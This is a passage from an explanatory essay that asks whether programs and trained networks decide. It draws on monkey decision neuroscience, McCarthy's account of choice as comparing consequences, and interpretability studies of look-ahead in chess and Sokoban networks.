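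Gold and Shadlen review experiments in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, some drifting together in one direction, and reports that direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in one part of the visual system respond to the motion from moment to moment. In an area involved in planning eye movements, neurons that favour the chosen target fire at an increasing rate, which climbs more steeply when the motion is clearer. About 70 milliseconds before the eyes move, these neurons reach roughly the same rate however long the monkey has taken, as one would expect if deliberation ended when the rate reached a threshold.

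Electrical stimulation gives stronger evidence because it changes the process from outside. When experimenters stimulated the motion-sensitive neurons, the monkeys chose the corresponding direction more often and faster, as if each moment's evidence for that direction had been stronger. Stimulating the planning area had a smaller effect on the choices and a modest one on their timing, as if a fixed amount had been added to the running total. In another experiment, stimulation forced an eye movement while the monkey was still watching the dots. The movement bent toward the target the monkey went on to choose, and bent further the more evidence had built up. So the areas that control movement seem to receive the developing decision before it is complete.

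Choices alone would not have established this because models of accumulation can predict similar choices while assuming fundamentally different mechanisms, as O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*. More recent work therefore combines choices with neural recordings. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, DePasquale, Brody and colleagues (2024) fit one model to rats' choices and to recordings from three regions of their brains.

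An ordinary image classifier adds up evidence but doesn't accumulate it over time. *Time-varying decision boundaries* distinguishes the "stopping problem", how much information to gather, from the "decision problem", which option to choose. Only the decision problem applies to a feedforward network, because it performs the same number of steps for a clear photograph as for a blurred one. Both problems can apply to other artificial networks. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network with internal loops, trained on a task in which shapes appear one after another, each favouring one of two targets, and the network can choose a target at any point.

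But accumulation to a bound is an easy standard to meet. *Sequential analysis and its applications to neuromorphic engineering* applies Wald's theory to electronic devices, and its examples of threshold crossing include a camera pixel that produces a signal when its voltage passes a limit. If crossing a bound were enough for a decision, the pixel would make one every time its voltage passed that limit.

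### The score and the act

When an applicant's predicted probability of default is 0.75, the bank still has to decide whether to lend. Wald's general theory of statistics separates prediction from decision. In this theory, a decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation, and a good rule depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as on what is probable.

Let p be the probability of default. If the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it makes a false alarm, at a cost F. If it lends to someone who defaults, it makes a miss, at a cost M. The expected costs are

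refuse: (1 − p) × F

lend: p × M

Refusing is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranging gives the rule

refuse if p > F / (F + M)

Two lenders could use the same network, believe the same prediction and still treat the applicant differently:

| Lender | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Applicant at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
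| Charity making small loans | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | lend |

The charity's expected cost is 0.75 if it lends and 1 if it refuses, so it lends to someone who will probably default.

In many classifiers, this last step happens outside the network. The digit recogniser produces ten numbers, and a separate line of code picks the largest. A post office could add another line that sends the letter to a clerk if the largest number is below 0.9. The network then supplies the score, and the step that commits to an action is an ordinary if-statement. (Whether a credit score can itself count as a decision is a question that courts have had to answer.)

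An engineer could also build the threshold into the network, which makes the two steps hard to tell apart. The commercial bank refuses a loan when the odds of default exceed 1 to 9, which is when the unit's sum exceeds −2.20. Adding 2.20 to the bias moves the threshold to zero and leaves every answer unchanged. The bias is now about −0.6, a single number that combines how common defaults are with how much they cost. Someone inspecting the unit could not tell whether the bank expected few defaults and considered each very costly, or expected more and considered each less costly. Gold and Shadlen describe the same difficulty with brains, where many combinations of expectations, values and criteria would produce the same choices.

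So saying that a network refused the applicant because it "weighed the evidence" may leave out the role of costs in the decision. The applicant might accept the prediction but object to those costs.

### Drawing the next word

A large language model usually picks each token, which is a word or part of a word, partly at random. The network computes a score z for each possible next token, and a standard formula makes each token's probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Another part of the program then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the token with the highest score.

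Most of these draws make little difference to the result, but a few can change it completely. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested this on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They recorded one answer to each question, then went back to every token and substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each one, they had the model finish the text 30 times.

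In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date. Until the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once the text contained the name "Mia", nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara instead. In a physics problem, the model wrote 9.8 when the correct answer was 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54 per cent at that point, and 8 had 29 per cent. The share of answers with at least one such sharp change ranged from none in a task about coin flips to 63 per cent in a task about joining the last letters of names. Some of these changes came at tokens as trivial as an opening bracket.

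Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas language models may decide what to say as they go. Someone who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" corrects the word, while a model might continue with a story about a hole. They add that this may not apply to a model that reasons in hidden text before it answers.

Later studies looked for forks in the long written reasoning of newer models. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. In over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by the model Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model had practically no alternative. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.67, close to that of a coin toss. These high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "wait", "however",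 "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of argument. When the researchers trained a larger model using updates from only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, it scored 11 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition than when they used all tokens.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a few tokens matter. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Given the same preceding text, the two versions' top choice for the next token differed at only about 1 to 4 per cent of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. The researchers then had the original model generate text, substituting the trained model's choice at just those positions. This reproduced the whole improvement in accuracy. Inserting random alternatives instead did not improve accuracy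 and often reduced it.

It is less clear that high entropy marks a decision about the argument. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, point out that a token's entropy combines uncertainty about whether to use a linking word, which one to use, and what substantive step comes next. A model may divide its probability between "so" and "thus" when the next step is already certain. In some models, linking words and formatting accounted for up to 41 per cent of the most uncertain tokens. In one model, however, the choice of linking word carried measurable information about what followed.

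Which tokens count as forks also depends on how a fork is defined. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) mostly picks out variables, digits and operators such as "=", whereas Wang and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions were among the most predictable tokens. On one set of competition problems, 83 per cent of the forks picked out by the 2026 method fall within or just after a key step of the solution.

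*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of its reasoning a model needs by deleting most of the sentences and asking the model to answer from the rest. Across six models, keeping the most uncertain sentences worked no better than keeping random ones. This is compatible with the results on training, because "however" can turn an argument in a new direction without containing anything the final answer needs. But it is evidence against the idea that the model does its thinking at the uncertain words.

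Forks resemble commitment in that the text after "Mia" depends heavily on that word. But the network only assigns the probabilities. When a random draw determines the token, nothing in the network favours that token over an equally probable alternative.

### More than compact branching

Whether weighing is a stronger sense of deciding depends partly on whether "weighing" describes a system's answers or its procedure. If it describes the answers, both units and trees can weigh. The enormous tree for 101 voters approves exactly the same loans as the unit, so in both of them enough votes on one side outweigh those on the other. The tree trades considerations off in this way without adding them up. Adding also doesn't guarantee a trade-off, since Nielsen's festival unit adds its inputs but doesn't trade them off when its threshold is 5.

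A system that weighs evidence keeps a single total, which every consideration affects and which shows how close the case was. We could not learn this from being told only that the system's output depends on a test. If the bank raises the committee's threshold from 51 votes to 67, an engineer changes one number in the unit but would have to rebuild most of the tree. The stimulation experiments relied on the same fact, because adding to the evidence and adding to the total should affect a monkey's speed and accuracy differently, and they did. Knowing that a system keeps a total therefore helps us predict what happens when someone interferes with it, which we could not do from a list of its answers.

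Weighing is therefore more than a compact form of branching, but it doesn't distinguish neural networks from conditional logic. The programmer's loop with a counter weighs votes as well as the unit does, and a pair of kitchen scales also weighs things against each other. The bank's original if-statement doesn't weigh its inputs, because no income can make up for a default.

In the loan example, the step that looks most like deciding is deriving the threshold by weighing the expected cost of lending against the expected cost of refusing. The bank's analyst did that once, on paper. The program that handles applications contains only the result, a comparison of p with 0.1, and it would run the same way if someone had picked that number at random.

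## Does deciding require comparing alternatives by their consequences?

On one theory, deciding means comparing alternatives by their consequences, as the bank's analyst did with lending and refusing, so the analyst decided and the program does not. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the mechanism behind a choice into two parts. The first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The second selects the action with the preferred result and carries it out.

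John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted a theory that engineers could build into robots. He called the mechanism free will, but offered the name "imitation free will" to readers who thought a machine could not have free will. The theory leaves out praise, blame and any awareness of having choices, because McCarthy believed in starting with the simplest cases.

### Greedy John

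McCarthy wrote the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and their effects that McCarthy and Hayes (1969) introduced in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. In this language, Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. A list of such results doesn't determine which action will happen. For a person called John with two possible actions, a further formula does:

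Choose(John, a₁, a₂, s) = if Prefers(John, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)) then a₁, else a₂

The formula returns a₁ if John prefers what a₁ would lead to over what a₂ would lead to. Otherwise, it returns a₂. McCarthy adds the rule that John does whatever Choose returns.

"Greedy John" always prefers the situation in which he is richer. Action A₁ would leave him with $2 million and A₂ with $1 million. He prefers the result of A₁, so Choose returns A₁ and he does it. Nothing here is random, and anyone who knew these facts could deduce what John will do. Yet his action depends partly on the result of A₂, which never happens, because he would have done A₂ if it had led to $3 million.

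The Choose formula is itself an if-then-else, as McCarthy acknowledges in a footnote, where he points out that programming languages such as Lisp contain the same construction. A deflationist could therefore say that even this theory reduces choice to conditional logic. But Choose tests what would follow from the system's own possible actions, whereas an ordinary if-statement like the bank's tests facts about the applicant.

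The bank could write its loan program in this way. For each applicant, the program would calculate the expected cost of lending and of refusing, and then take the cheaper action. While a default costs 9 and a wrongly refused loan costs 1, it gives the same answers as the program that compares the probability of default with 0.1. Now suppose that the government begins to insure loans, so that a default costs the bank only 0.2, and a clerk updates the bank's list of costs. For the applicant with a 0.75 probability of default, the results are:

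| | Before insurance | After insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of lending | 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Expected cost of refusing | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Program that compares costs | refuse | lend |
| Program with the 0.1 threshold | refuse | refuse |

The threshold program never reads the list of costs, so it keeps refusing until someone works out that the threshold should now be 0.83.

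McCarthy also considered a looser theory, in which a system prefers one action to another without regard to their results. A digit recogniser would satisfy this theory by picking the digit with the highest score, even if nothing in it represented what happens to a letter when the post office reads a 1 as a 7. McCarthy doubted the theory because he could not see how to represent everyday preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

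### Situation-action rules

McCarthy contrasted choice with situation-action rules, which go straight from features of the situation to an action. When something flies at a person's eye, the person blinks without comparing the results of blinking and not blinking. A person makes a choice in McCarthy's sense when they stop in front of a thorny bush and weigh the shorter path against the risk to their eyes. He thought almost all animal behaviour and much human behaviour followed situation-action rules. By this standard, the bank's if-statement, its single unit and its threshold program all follow such rules too.

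The same contrast can arise between two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The usual program tries each legal move, works out what could follow, and picks the move with the best outcome. But fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in the game, so a second program could store the same moves in a table and only look up the current position. The two programs would play every game identically, but McCarthy counts only the one that looks ahead as choosing, so his criterion is a system's internal structure.

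Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, built chess programs of the second type for endings with five or fewer pieces. To fill such a table, a computer can work backwards from checkmate and compare the moves in each position by where they lead. The comparing is finished before the game starts, as with the bank's threshold. A table for the full game would be far too large, and McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for full chess must look ahead. Researchers have since tested this conjecture on trained networks.

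### Six baffles

An experimenter can't read an animal's program, so McCarthy proposed a behavioural test for apes. The ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize then hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could predict where each push would send the prize. But with only one baffle, it could also learn a rule such as "when the baffle points left, push right", and the experimenter might not be able to tell which it was doing.

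McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles, each with two positions, which the experimenter sets at random before every trial. Of the 64 possible settings, the ape trains on 32 and is then tested on the other 32. McCarthy thought that if the ape got these right without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces. Memorising the first 32 settings would not help, and an ape that guessed would get all 32 new ones right about once in four billion attempts.

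An ape could not pass this test by memorising, but it might pass by using a simple rule. If the last baffle on each side determined who got the prize, an ape that had learned to check only those two baffles would succeed on all 64 settings without working out how the prize would bounce.

Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2012), in *What cognitive strategies do orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) use*, gave three orangutans 64 different arrangements of a tube with a walnut in the middle, which they had to move left or right. The walnut might drop through a gap towards the orangutan or towards the experimenter, and each end of the tube could be open or closed. Two of the three animals solved the task. The researchers then calculated how well various simple rules would have done on the same trials. They concluded that the successful orangutans may have combined a few rules, based mainly on the ends of the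 tube, which could take less effort than simulating each trial.

Tecwyn and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lethmate, in which an orangutan chose between two keys. Each key opened a box that held another key, and only one of these second keys opened the box with the food. The orangutan could see what was in every box, and taking one key blocked access to the other. It paused for an average of 6.5 seconds before choosing, and took the right key in 312 of 400 trials, or 78 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This looks more like the orangutan was comparing where each key would lead, although over 400 trials it could also have learned a way to choose correctly without comparing.

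Failure on such a test can be hard to interpret too. Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, gave orangutans and bonobos a box in which food rested on one of eight rotating paddles, above four exits, only one of them open. Most of the apes managed sequences of up to three turns when they could start with the paddle holding the food, but they did badly when they had to turn other paddles first to prepare the route. The researchers suggest that the apes may have struggled to resist moving the food immediately. An animal with that difficulty might fail even if it could predict the results of its actions.

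McCarthy also described what evidence from inside an animal might look like. He suspected that a frog reacts directly to two flies it sees. But suppose that tasting a fly activates part of the frog's brain in a pattern that depends on the kind of fly, and that seeing a fly activates the same area weakly. If a frog that saw two flies showed the two patterns one after the other, and then consistently chose by taste, McCarthy would accept that it had compared the results.

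### Options in a determined system

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that a program can choose even if its instructions determine its move, and McCarthy considered Drescher's account of choice close to his own. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a virtual world whose program fixes everything that happens in it. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It values the fruit and disvalues falling, so it moves right. For Drescher, choosing is this computation, which selects an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it.

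The computation takes place even though its outcome is fixed, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though the total is settled in advance. In a passage from *Good and Real* (2006) that Clark quotes in a review, Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which exerts force even if the laws of physics determined beforehand that it would. The calculation also affects what happens. The agent avoids moving left because it worked out what would follow if it did. An agent that skipped the calculation, on the grounds that nothing can change the future, would reach the fruit less reliably.

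This is a good reply if choosing is a kind of process. Some philosophers believe that a real choice requires more than one possible future. They would answer that adding doesn't require this, so the comparison doesn't address their view. If the laws of nature turned out to be deterministic, their requirement would mean that people don't make real choices either.

The AI researcher David McAllester discussed the word "could" in a reply to a question on a computer science blog, *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). McAllester says that while a chess program is still calculating, its move is already determined, yet it is true that the computer could move its pawn, because this means that moving the pawn is one of its legal options. A reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it might fly in one direction or another.

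McCarthy (2000) defines what one part of a system can do by supposing that we disconnect its outputs and supply any signals we like in their place. The part can bring about whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about. In an example with three simple machines, one works as a counter, and another adds 2 to it at the first step and 1 at every later step. The counter reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and never shows 1. It would have shown 1 if the second machine had added 1 at the first step, so by McCarthy's definition that machine can make the counter show 1, even though it never will.

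The adding machine therefore has an option in this sense, although nothing inside it represents that option. McCarthy distinguishes what a system can achieve from what it knows it can achieve. A chess program lists its legal moves and scores each one. The adding machine and the rock have no such list, so neither makes a choice in McCarthy's sense, even if it has options.

### If the answers are the same, why should the structure matter?

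Saying that one tic-tac-toe program chooses and the other doesn't may seem arbitrary because they make the same moves, but the philosopher Ned Block took a similar position about intelligence, that two systems can behave the same way even though only one is intelligent. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that stores every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It continues in the same way after each new sentence.

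The machine would respond sensibly to anything a person typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers must have thought of it. Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. The tic-tac-toe table relays choices in much the same way, because a person or program already compared the moves in each position when filling it in.

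The computer scientist Drew McDermott disagrees with Block. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he argues that such a table need not come from people thinking up replies. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it step by step into a table with the same answers. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott thinks anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

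A programmer could produce the tic-tac-toe table this way, by running the look-ahead program on every position. Yet McDermott's argument is weaker for deciding than for intelligence. Intelligence is a lasting property that a program might keep when someone rewrites it in another form, whereas a decision happens at a particular time. The table program doesn't compare moves when it plays, so any comparison must have happened when the programmer filled in the table.

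Other philosophers reject the appeal to inner structure. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. Pelczar goes further in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way have the same cognitive properties, even if one is a brain and the other looks up its responses in an enormous set of spreadsheets. If deciding is a cognitive property, then on his view the two tic-tac-toe programs decide to the same extent.

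McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, suggests a practical test for such disputes, which is whether describing a machine in mental terms helps us understand its structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. Suppose the rules of tic-tac-toe change so that three in a row loses. An engineer can make the program that looks ahead play the new game properly by reversing its preference, but would have to work out the table again from scratch. Knowing that a program compares results therefore helps us predict how it will respond when the results, or the preferences between them, change. Pelczar could answer that a table equal to the program in every respect would have to cover the new rules too. That is true, but such a table would need a full set of moves for every version of the game that anyone might introduce.

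Tables of this kind soon become too large to build. Block roughly assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that people exchange about 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, so this doesn't damage it. But if an actual machine or animal does well in far more situations than it could have stored, we can infer that it isn't relying on a table alone.

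Success in new situations still doesn't show that a system compares consequences. The unit that finds the majority among 101 votes gives the right answer for combinations of votes that nobody has cast, even though it predicts nothing. A better test is to change what the actions lead to. In McCarthy's experiment, the ape and its rival could swap places after training. An ape that predicts where the prize will land, and wants it, should change its choice of lever on the next trial. An ape that has only learned which lever goes with which arrangement of baffles should keep sending the prize to its rival until it learns a new rule.

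### Does practice put an end to deciding?

Comparing consequences takes time, and McCarthy observes that people often practise an action so that they can do it without comparing them. A loan officer might spend the first year working out what would happen if the bank lent to each applicant, but after twenty years glance at the form and refuse. On McCarthy's theory, the experienced officer is reacting to the form and no longer making a choice. This is awkward because we usually think experience makes people better at deciding.

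Someone may be able to compare alternatives without doing so on every occasion. Even after years of refusing at a glance, the officer can go back to comparing lending with refusing if the government starts insuring loans. The threshold program can't, because it contains neither the costs nor any way of using them. The officer may also have made an earlier decision to rely on a quick rule, having judged that it would work well enough.

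Skilled people often mix the two procedures. In a comment on McAllester's chess example, an International Master, the rank below Grandmaster, recalled McAllester asking him in the 1980s how many moves he usually considered in a position. He answered two or three. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so practice seems to have ruled out most of them and left him comparing only the few that remained.

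Even so, McCarthy's sense of choosing is narrower than some scientific uses of "decide". Neuroscientists say the monkeys in Gold and Shadlen's review decided which way the dots were moving. After long training, a monkey may move its eyes in direct response to the dots' direction, without predicting what would happen if it looked the other way. In that case, the monkey weighs evidence and commits to an answer, but McCarthy would say it only reacts.

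### How much prediction is enough?

Greedy John hardly predicts anything, because the results of both actions are already stored as facts. He only looks up two numbers and compares them. McCarthy thought this might be about the simplest system that still involves free will. But if a program contained only this comparison, a compiler that removes unnecessary work could establish in advance that 2 million is more than 1 million and replace the whole program with an instruction to do A₁. The choice would then exist only in the source code. Counting jumps in machine code led to a similar problem, since a compiler can remove those too.

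The problem is less serious for systems that face many different situations. A compiler would have to produce the table that is too large to build in order to do all of a chess program's comparing in advance. The program therefore has to make its comparisons during the game, which is why McCarthy thought size makes a philosophical difference here.

The predictions can be rough. In McCarthy's theory, a predicted result is an approximate description in whatever terms the system uses, and it may be only probable. The bank's program that compares costs predicts a single number for each action. The predictions can also stop after one step. McCarthy's simplest case requires only one set of alternatives, whereas chess programs look several moves ahead.

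A system may not need to compare two results with each other. McCarthy mentions that a chess program might stop at the first move that is good enough, and McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that "decides what to do" by inferring that some strategy will achieve its goal. Programs like these compare a predicted result with a standard and look for another action if the result falls short. It seems essential that a different prediction could have led to a different action. If the bank's program calculated both expected costs, printed them in a report, and then applied the 0.1 threshold anyway, the predictions would play no part in its answer.

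Beyond this minimum, McCarthy thought free will came in degrees. He wrote in 2000 that a car has none, a chess program has a little and a human has a lot. The chess programs he knew scored moves one at a time and compared only the scores. People compare the consequences in more detail, and they can also think about their options as a set. A chess player may call a position "cramped" because it offers few moves that aren't disastrous. Someone may drive to work instead of cycling so that they can go shopping on the way home if they want to. People sometimes reduce their own options too, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love someone until death. McCarthy found it too difficult to write formulas for when people do this.

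## Do trained networks compare alternatives before they settle on an output?

McCarthy conjectured that success at full chess requires look-ahead. Neural networks now play chess well, but nobody wrote the rules they follow, so researchers can't test the conjecture by reading the program. They have to search for look-ahead in a network's activity, the numbers its units output while it processes a position.

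McCarthy holds that a system chooses only if it selects an action by comparing predicted results, so look-ahead alone is not enough. A network might represent a future step, such as the square a knight will reach two moves from now, without representing any alternative. It might also represent several options but select one without using predictions of where each would lead.

### Reading activity and changing it

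Researchers can study a network's activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from that activity. They might record a chess network's activity in thousands of positions, note where the knight landed two moves later, and train the probe to predict that square from the recording. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activity for each possible answer and picks the largest. If the probe does well on new positions, the activity contains information about the knight's future square. Researchers keep probes simple because a complicated one might compute the answer itself. As a further check, they train the same probe on the activity of a network with random weights.

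However, a network may contain information that it never uses, like the bank program that prints both expected costs in a report but does not use them in its decisions. A probe could read both costs, but changing them while the program was running would not affect which applicants it approved. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although writing them takes no planning.

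Altering the costs in the bank's program is an intervention, a change to a system's internal activity made to test whether the output changes. Researchers can set some of a network's activity to zero, replace it with activity recorded on a different input (called patching), or add a pattern to it (called steering). The experiments that stimulated monkeys' neurons were also interventions. Only an intervention shows that the network uses a representation, and researchers still need to compare its effect with that of random changes of similar size, since a large enough change will disrupt any network. If an intervention has no effect, the representation may be spread over more places than the researchers changed.

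### Chess without a search program

Most strong chess engines that use a neural network also have a search program, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to rate them. Such an engine compares alternatives by their results whatever happens inside the network, because programmers wrote the comparison into the search. In *Grandmaster-level chess without search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play without a search program. It learned from position ratings by Stockfish, another chess engine, and played at close to grandmaster level. "Without search" describes only the code around the network, so the network's layers might still have learned to search, or they might have learned a vast number of rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight.

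*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a similar network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest engine built around a neural network. The paper studies Leela's policy network without its search program. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it plays at least as well as the one from Google DeepMind. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activity square by square.

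Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had a single winning move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activity on h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a copy of each position with a slight alteration that greatly changed Leela's preference but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activity on one square at a time with the activity from the altered copy. Doing this in layer 10 for the landing square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first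 move's landing square, the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that seemed to carry information from the later landing square back to the first one. A single number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls this transfer. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other numbers to zero together had much less effect. A probe could identify the later landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

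These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that Leela had solved. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares lines.

### A second line of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela looks further ahead and whether it considers alternative moves. The earlier study had found look-ahead to the third move, counting both players' moves. Cruz found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weak signs of it to the seventh. Using probes, Cruz could identify the squares where the opponent's replies would land, but patching those squares had no clear direct effect on Leela's move.

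To test whether Leela compares alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about a half. Patching the square where B's follow-up move would land often made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the square for A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. In these positions, Leela's probability of playing A depends partly on what could happen after B, much as Greedy John's choice depended on both results.

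Cruz acknowledges that this could still be sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. The mechanism varies with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and in some other types of puzzle no single head matters much. A general procedure for looking ahead would probably vary less. But the same head handles similar patterns whether they involve the third, fifth or seventh move, so Leela doesn't seem to have learned a separate rule for each distance.

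More evidence about alternatives comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They split the activity of a newer version of Leela into "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's two most probable moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the features on the two lists appeared on both. When Leela strongly preferred one move, the figure fell below 2 per cent.

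Leela seems to work out its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. It then gives each move a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The chess programs McCarthy knew worked in much the same way, so this could still count as comparing alternatives if the scores depend on the predicted results of each move.

Lin and colleagues examined this in a position where White's queen can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, behind a pawn capture with 35.8 per cent. They then copied the feature for "the opponent's rook covers this square" onto h7. The queen move's probability fell to 9.3 per cent, as it should if the rook could take the queen. So the probability depended partly on what Black could do next. But it also depended on White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When they removed the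 feature for that pawn, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent.

### Looking ahead and playing something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often does not play a checkmate it has found, which should not happen if its predictions settled its move. They applied Leela's final step to the activity after each layer to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer, but Leela's final output was a different move.

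Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. A probe could read the later landing square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles Leela solved. As before, setting the same attention number to zero made the correct move less likely. But the last layers favoured safer moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in about two-thirds of them Leela instead played a quiet move, which neither captured a piece nor gave check.

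Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela preferred, and the correct move scored higher in 97 per cent of cases. So Leela's estimates usually identified the better result when it was given both positions, but it did not select its move by comparing them. Its training doesn't seem to have rewarded the wrong moves, since the network learns to match the results of a search, and the search favoured the correct move in 99.4 per cent of these puzzles.

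The researchers tested whether a learned preference for safety was responsible by steering Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with the same change, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Leela therefore meets McCarthy's criterion only in part. Its predictions affect the probabilities of its moves, but so do habits of safe play, which work more like his situation-action rules. His conjecture about chess also gets partial support, because the policy network learned to look ahead in hard positions without being programmed to. This shows that a network can look ahead without a search program, but not that strong play requires look-ahead.

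### Two routes for a box

More detailed evidence about selection comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs through its layers several times before each move and learns by "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which good outcomes earn a reward but the network has no built-in program for predicting what a move would do.

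Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They studied a network that plays a box-pushing game, and trained probes to read from it, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the results usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers gave the network extra time by making the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted the player's later actions more accurately.

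They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which a box could. The network normally took the short route. The researchers steered it away from that route and towards the start of the long one, using the patterns that the probes had learned. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of levels for the player's route and 56 to 81 per cent for the box's. Random patterns of similar size worked in 4 to 34 per cent, so the network uses the routes it represents.

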